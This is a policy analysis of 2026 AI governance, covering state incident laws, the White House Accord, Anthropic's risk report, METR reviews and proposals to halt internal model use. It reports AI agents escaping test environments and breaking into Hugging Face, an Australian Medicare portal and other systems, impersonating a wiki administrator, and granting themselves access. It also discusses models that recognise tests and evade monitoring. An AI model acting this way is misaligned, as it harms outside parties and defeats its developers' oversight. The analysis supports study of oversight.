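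Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, according to Spencer Fane. On 2 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

### How close this came to licensing

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single one created it. The government set the standards, influenced who got early access and decided when companies could release their models. That fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. The order against Anthropic was closer to a power to stop, since Fable 5 was already on sale, although the order worked by imposing a licence requirement.

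Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this the worst version of it. Officials acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and under a law that Congress had not designed for the purpose. They also acted after the launch, when withdrawal did the most damage to customers. Anthropic similarly argued in its own defence that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It later developed its support for a power to block releases in a draft bill.

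The administration could reply that it faced a possible danger to national security and had no AI statute to use. Conner concedes that its action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Because there were no published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce was responding to the model or to the company. Conner also warns that a president could secretly favour one party or one company when choosing who gets a new model first.

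The case weakens the idea that a government that rejects licensing will leave developers alone. The administration wanted to avoid burdening the industry, yet within two weeks it had burdened one company more heavily than any of the state disclosure laws does. A developer might reasonably prefer that the government's power to stop a model be written into law, with a known test and a right to go to court. That preference would mainly concern release, however, because the government had shown little interest in how developers used their models internally.

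### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests. The administration responded with another voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Its name uses the term that Trump had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

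Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. "Robust internal controls" monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
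2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they are working.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

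The first layer covers training, so it applies to models that nobody outside the company can use. But the four layers do not mention internal use by name. If "deployment" means supplying customers, a finished model that only staff use could count as neither in training nor deployed. The controls on hacking would be most useful if they covered the period when only staff use a model, since several of the incidents involved models that the companies were still testing.

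The external auditor may find that a company's controls have failed, but only the company has the power to act on the finding. None of the four layers sends a report to the government or the public. By contrast, Illinois will require developers to publish redacted audit reports starting in 2028.

The Accord has no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

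If a large developer included the four layers in the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state's Attorney General could sue it for breaking those promises. But SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include the four layers.

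## What reports and disclosures revealed in 2026

Most of what the public learned in 2026 about the dangers of internal use came from developers' announcements and from evaluators they had given access. The new laws contributed little. California keeps the quarterly summaries confidential and will not publish its first annual incident report until 2027. The year's best-known incidents also did not meet the state's definition of a reportable event.

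### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models. An agent running on these models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to satisfy the goal of the test. A Reuters story of 22 July, carried by FBC News as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), dates the break-in to the previous week. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models were responsible.

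Hugging Face also investigated, rebuilding a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. It found that the agent had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could change Hugging Face's private source code. It found no sign that the agent had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Many other companies build on what Hugging Face hosts, so tampering could have spread widely.

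OpenAI's fuller report came out five weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that only it could use. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that its training might have inadvertently rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In a separate test, another internal model had given itself new administrator access.

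OpenAI announced the break-in within about a week. The public heard only afterwards of the earlier warnings, which would have been more useful for preventing it. No American law required OpenAI to tell a government about the break-in or the warnings. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office, whose non-binding guidelines treat serious cyberattacks as reportable.

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, California might have learned less than the public did. The short incident report the law requires does not have to explain what in the model's training caused the behaviour, or whether the company had seen it before.

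### Later and slower disclosures

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

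Hugging Face had the logs and the skill to reconstruct what had happened to it. The Australian government apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion, so it depended on OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, to report it. A legal deadline like California's might not have shortened the three-month wait. Its 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so the effect would have depended on when OpenAI recognised what its agent had done.

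OpenAI also doesn't seem to have been legally obliged to tell Australia. SB 53 did not require it, because nobody was hurt. Australia's privacy law makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for notifying people of a breach, so it doesn't clearly apply to a company whose software broke in. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because SB 53's clause on sharing incident reports doesn't mention foreign governments.

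In another incident, which became public early in September, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. In late May they began to impersonate one of its administrators. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. The damage to the disused wiki was slight, but a regulator would want to know, as an early warning, that agents were coordinating on a public website and impersonating a person.

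### The incident Anthropic missed

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its own Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, so the company had gone about seven months without noticing it.

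The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The breadth of the search is reassuring, though it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

Developers can't report incidents they haven't found, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how hard they must look. A careless company may therefore have less to report than a careful one. Preparing for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to find something that an internal search had missed, before METR had read anything.

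Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also varied with the audience. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its public post of 31 August, blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But in a letter to Congress, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints in which the safety advocate Nathan Calvin raised the letter and noted that the company later walked it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. Cal OES receives confidential summaries and, unlike Congress, which had the public post, may have nothing to compare them with.

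### Why these events fell outside SB 53

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. These cases did not meet that definition, because the models broke into other people's systems and nobody was hurt. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires far more damage than any of these cases caused.

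In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agent got out of the closed environment the company had put it in, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

Deception of the developer is the hardest category to rule out, because it doesn't require actual harm. The agent at Hugging Face was apparently trying to cheat on OpenAI's test, which could be called deceiving OpenAI. The exception for tests might not apply, since it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. But the model must use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, and an agent that breaks through a barrier hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The incident must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

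| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Closest category in SB 53 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | May 2026 | Apparently months before the announcement | Early September | Deception | The agents impersonated a wiki administrator and did not, as far as is known, deceive OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 2026 | By September | September | Loss of control | Death or injury |
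| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 2026 | By 21 July, with warning signs weeks earlier | 21 July | Loss of control, perhaps deception | Death or injury, or clear deception of OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | By July 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | Loss of control | Death or injury |

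New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not have covered these events either. New York's original RAISE Act would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it included critical failures of a company's controls even when nobody was hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins, although SB 53 did not require either disclosure. That counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. But the companies chose the timing, OpenAI apparently failed to disclose what its agents had done on the wiki, and the public can't know how many similar events have stayed secret.

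### Anthropic's August risk report

Unlike an incident report, a risk report can cover dangers that have not yet caused harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long document published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. These include an internal model, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A developer can therefore write publicly about an unreleased model without revealing its name.

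Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was less confident in it than before, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

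Some of the admissions directly concern internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. Other admissions concern training mistakes, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish any of this about an unreleased model.

Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also considers misalignment it might have missed. A model could be misaligned only in certain situations, or "pervasively" misaligned, in nearly everything it does. Anthropic considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train bad ones, the way it trained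 the current ones and its tests of their behaviour.

The report then describes safeguards, such as monitoring, limits on what agents can reach, and review of the code they write. Anthropic expects these to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or limited to certain situations. It is less sure about a model that is secretly misaligned in every situation, and calls the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against one. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists. Anthropic lists reasons to doubt this claim, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

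The report also treats catastrophe as less likely to come from customers' use than from internal use, at least for misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. If that is right, a law that requires detailed reports only when a model goes on sale focuses on the smaller part of this danger.

Anthropic wrote the August report under its own safety policy. For SB 53 it has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, then even though the August report was candid, SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks gives the Attorney General little to enforce on Anthropic's internal use.

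### What METR concluded in October

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on that document. They did not examine the models or the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

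The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Their main reason was that the July models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They placed less weight on safeguards and on alignment training, which is meant to give a model the goals its developers intend. Their reassurance therefore weakens whenever the company builds a more capable model. The review appeared three months after the date the report covered, and the company kept developing new models in the meantime.

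The reviewers found the report's conclusion more convincing than its argument. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is serious because Anthropic's case relies on ruling out pervasive misalignment, and a model that recognises tests could pass them without being safe. Since the methods might give the same answer for a safe model and a dangerous one, they can't provide much assurance, even if the answer is correct.

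The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the overall risk low, because they based that judgement mostly on the models' limits. But someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to know it. Cal OES, which is entitled only to summaries, could make the same mistake.

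In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's earlier February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Outside review can evidently expose a weak argument even when the developer chooses the reviewer and controls the evidence. It is less clear that the developer has to act on the criticism, since Anthropic was free to keep using the models whatever METR wrote.

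### Access and redaction

The terms of such reviews changed during the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

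On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team of six from METR was receiving nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk staff, along with company computers and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. METR's October reviewers had begun their work before the announcement and didn't have this access.

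Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't guarantee that the public sees more. METR used the private risk report and much other internal data for its November review of automated research, but Anthropic heavily redacted the accompanying study of research speed. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement of it.

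The subject matter probably explains much of the difference between the spring and November. Evidence that a model misbehaves is embarrassing but of little use to a rival, while evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help the rival do the same. If so, confidentiality will be hardest to overcome for AI research that speeds itself up, where outsiders most need early warning.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so checking them would achieve little at present. Published evidence would let developers copy safety methods that work elsewhere, since they mostly learn about one another's work from public documents. It would also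 bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to their hosts. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR explained its methods in its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but did not include its prompts or code.

### What developers could report about internal models

California, New York and Illinois require summaries of internal risk but specify little about what the summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose four kinds of information that would make such reports useful and consider what could go wrong with each.

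| Kind of information | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Danger of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, how internal models differ from public ones, and the share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can spot jumps in ability and judge how fast AI is taking over research | Rivals learn the company's strategy, and may speed up their own research in response |
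| Usage | The tasks that models do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can estimate how far the effects of an accident might spread | The company reveals its working methods, and may attract criticism or regulation |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems, attempts to fool them, and scores on tests for misbehaviour | Experts can find weaknesses, and governments can see whether the safeguards match the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
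| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff can report problems | Outsiders can check whether the company has considered the main dangers | A company may avoid examining itself closely, or excuse its own rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones |

Several of these entries apply to events in 2026. The evidence that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring belongs under safety mitigations, where a full public account could help an attacker. The November redactions mostly protected what Charnock and colleagues call capabilities and usage. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report their use of computing power in rough or adjusted figures that show a trend but not the actual amounts.

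Charnock and colleagues see a danger in governance reports that is harder to avoid. A company that must disclose every bad result has a reason not to look for one. Keeping the reports confidential reduces the embarrassment, but a regulator might still object to what it reads. They reply that a company benefits from finding a weakness before it causes an incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts fits that view, although the search came after the company had to admit to three break-ins.

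They recognise that companies may not want to report everything at once, so they pick four items to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do when it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

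OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. It might have made a difference if the company had already told a regulator how it would respond to such behaviour. A written plan couldn't have made anyone act on the warnings, but the regulator could have asked afterwards whether the company had followed it, which would have made a failure to act easier to prove.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The earlier reports would cover cases where a model comes into heavy use and goes on sale between two quarterly summaries. But developers would have to recognise such changes themselves, and frequent changes might tempt them to write hurried reports.

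They acknowledge that verification remains the main weakness. They think developers have only weak incentives to understate their risks, because regulators can later hold developers' published safety rules against them. That is plausible for precise commitments but less convincing for the vague claims Cotra describes, which later evidence can rarely disprove.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

When outsiders can't check a report, employees may be the only people who know it is wrong or incomplete. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had earlier co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

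The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

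Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives evaluators access to its secrets needs rules about what staff may tell them, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. OpenAI may have enforced its rules in good faith and still frightened other staff into saying less. Outsiders can't determine what happened without seeing the communications at issue, which OpenAI presumably wants to protect.

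The dispute matters for disclosure even if OpenAI is right about the facts. An evaluator depends on employees to explain internal data and point out what is missing from it. If employees think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly, they will tell the evaluator less, and it may not realise this.

SB 53's whistleblower protections could well cover safety researchers, but they would not clearly protect an employee who takes concerns to a private evaluator such as METR. Such an employee largely depends on the employer's permission and on the terms the evaluator has negotiated.

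## Proposals to add a power to stop internal use

By autumn 2026, neither the American state laws nor the White House Accord let anyone outside a company halt its internal use of a model, and lawyers doubted that the European Commission could. Five proposals published between September and November addressed this gap. They range from an advocacy group's plan under which companies would only be asked for information to a bill in Congress that would ban some systems outright. None had become law by early December. The plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has two rows in the table because it contains two different powers.

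| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's disclosure plan | A developer uses AI to develop new models | The developer | Nothing to prove | No wait before the use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington | The risk is foreseeable and imminent | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing an assessment |
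| Amodei's power to block | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | The government | The risk to the public is unacceptable | Left to an administrative process |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model is significantly more capable | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | The increase in capability | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Commons committee report | Risk thresholds that Britain has yet to define | The government, accountable to Parliament | The model's risk, measured against those thresholds | Before release as well as after |
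| Sanders and Casar bill | A system is superintelligent or has a listed "precursor" trait | Congress, in advance | The system fits the definition | No waiting period, because the system is illegal |

### A duty to disclose how AI builds AI

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, made the mildest proposal, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

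Under this plan, a company that uses AI in its research would have to report, without anyone first deciding whether a model is dangerous. The duty would therefore cover automated research that falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and, unlike Representative Moran's bill, wouldn't depend on the word "unprompted".

Under a transparency requirement, the developer would still decide whether to continue using AI internally. An official who learned that AI was doing nearly all of a company's research would need some other law to do anything about it.

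The other difficulty with this plan is secrecy, because companies would be asked for the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study. Companies would probably insist on confidential reports, which would leave outside researchers no better informed than they are now.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its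 assessment.

A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

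The draft covers a model's "release or use", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's account. On a plain reading, "use" includes the developer's own use, so the draft would give the federal government a way to stop internal use. Unlike the export order of June, this power would not depend on the nationality of a company's engineers.

The casualty and damage figures match those in California's SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they manage a foreseeable and material risk of that size. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that such a risk was also imminent before it could stop anything. That threshold is reasonable for requiring a report but very high for a power to stop, because officials would have to wait until a disaster was close.

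The break-ins of 2026 would probably not have met the proposed standard. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent got out of its test environment and carried out a cyberattack, so two of the three listed sources of risk were arguably present. But the attack injured nobody, and no public account puts the damage close to $1 billion. The government could have argued that the same model might do far worse next time, but it would have struggled to prove that this was imminent. Its case would have been even weaker weeks earlier, when OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs.

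The word "imminent" fits the slower dangers of internal use even less well. A model might tamper with its successor's training months before anyone gets hurt. When a company's research is speeding up, the government may be unable to show that a disaster is imminent until it is too late to prevent it.

The reporting deadline also has a gap. The 72 hours start when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who notices something alarming in the first week of a long review could finish the review before telling anyone.

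Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and thought Anthropic's leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require published frameworks and yearly audits. Hashim also argued that passing a weak law while Congress was unusually open to regulation could prevent a stronger one later.

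Hashim's most serious criticism is that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is today. In June, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market by letter, without having to show a judge anything. Whether it could still do so under Anthropic's bill depends on how the bill treats the government's existing powers. Officials would have an additional tool if export controls stayed available, but they would lose that faster option if a court decided that the new procedure was the only lawful way to block a model.

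Anthropic defended most of the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had advocated them since June. Its one concession concerned wording that would have overridden some state laws, which the company admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, according to Stanciuc. Gold (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the episode still put a company with a reputation for promoting safety on the defensive.

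Fairness is a good reason to involve a judge. In court, officials would have had to present their case against Fable 5, and Anthropic could have answered it. But a judge can also hear both sides under a lower standard, such as the "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047, so fairness doesn't explain why the danger must be imminent.

### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline of federal legislation considerably stronger than his company's draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, had already called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

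The first three of his five principles concern information (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Companies would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, covering the model's alignment, the company's monitoring and its security. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safeguards are adequate and work as described.

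The assessment rule would close one of the larger gaps in SB 53, which requires developers to summarise only the assessments they choose to make. The testing rule is also stricter than the October draft, which would have required evaluators to register but not to hold a licence.

Amodei then proposed that the government be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if this presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions, which were Anthropic's main complaint about what happened in June. Officials could act before harm was imminent.

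"Unacceptable" is a vague word, and Governor Hochul had objected to New York's original RAISE Act for being similarly vague. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because he thinks the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

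The burden of proof may matter more than the wording. In October, METR's reviewers thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company hadn't proved it. On that evidence, an agency that had to prove the risk was unacceptable would have had no case, whereas Anthropic might have had to stop using the models internally if it had to prove the risk was acceptable.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than safety, and computing power strongly affects how fast research goes. But a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research.

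### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's fourth principle would limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Of the five proposals, only this one was written specifically for the moment when a developer starts using a new model internally. It is weaker than approval because the company could go ahead once the time ran out, unless the agency extended it. But it would apply without proof that the model was dangerous, so it avoids much of the argument about evidence.

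Outside evaluators could use the time. METR published its October review 67 days after Anthropic's risk report came out and 97 days after the date the report covered. Under a 90-day rule, a similar review could have arrived before the model began work on its successor, provided the developer finished its own report promptly.

However, the rule's effect would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted it. A developer that improved its model in many small steps might argue that none of them made it "significantly" more capable. The wait also applies only to research on future models. During those 60 to 90 days, staff could still use the new model to write product software, an outsider could steal its weights, and the model could act against its developer's instructions.

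Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, so he has to draw a line somewhere. At one end, companies have used models for years to make chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involved in the process or able to understand it. He thinks no company should do this, and that AI may soon be capable of it.

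Lifland estimated how much difference the wait would make, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. The table gives his median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
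| Wait of 14 days, throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The 14-day figure comes from Anthropic. Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait two weeks after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted this delay. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) dates the delay from November to January and notes that Reuters contrasted the two weeks with the much longer wait that Amodei wants in law.

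The mathematician Olle Häggström found the pledge so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. They can both be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland is estimating how much safer it makes everyone else. The safety benefit is small because the company's research continues while the training run waits.

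### The charge of regulatory capture

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call to slow down. But when Amodei set out what the law should contain, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

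The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic had circulated its October draft privately, and the draft would have overridden some state laws and set a standard that the government could rarely meet. A large company can also pay for evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor.

Sacks's charge fits the November plan less well. The power to block training and the waiting period would fall hardest on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He also rejects the idea that following the rules should protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) often criticizes Anthropic but strongly agrees with both positions. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists kept promoting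 something closer to the October text.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's measures could gain months, but Lifland doubts that this is enough.

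### The Commons committee's case for statutory powers

Britain has more experience than most countries of testing frontier models, but it has no law on their safety. Its AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. They think this arrangement is under threat.

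The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the matter in October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs why they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Officials and staff from the institute gave evidence last.

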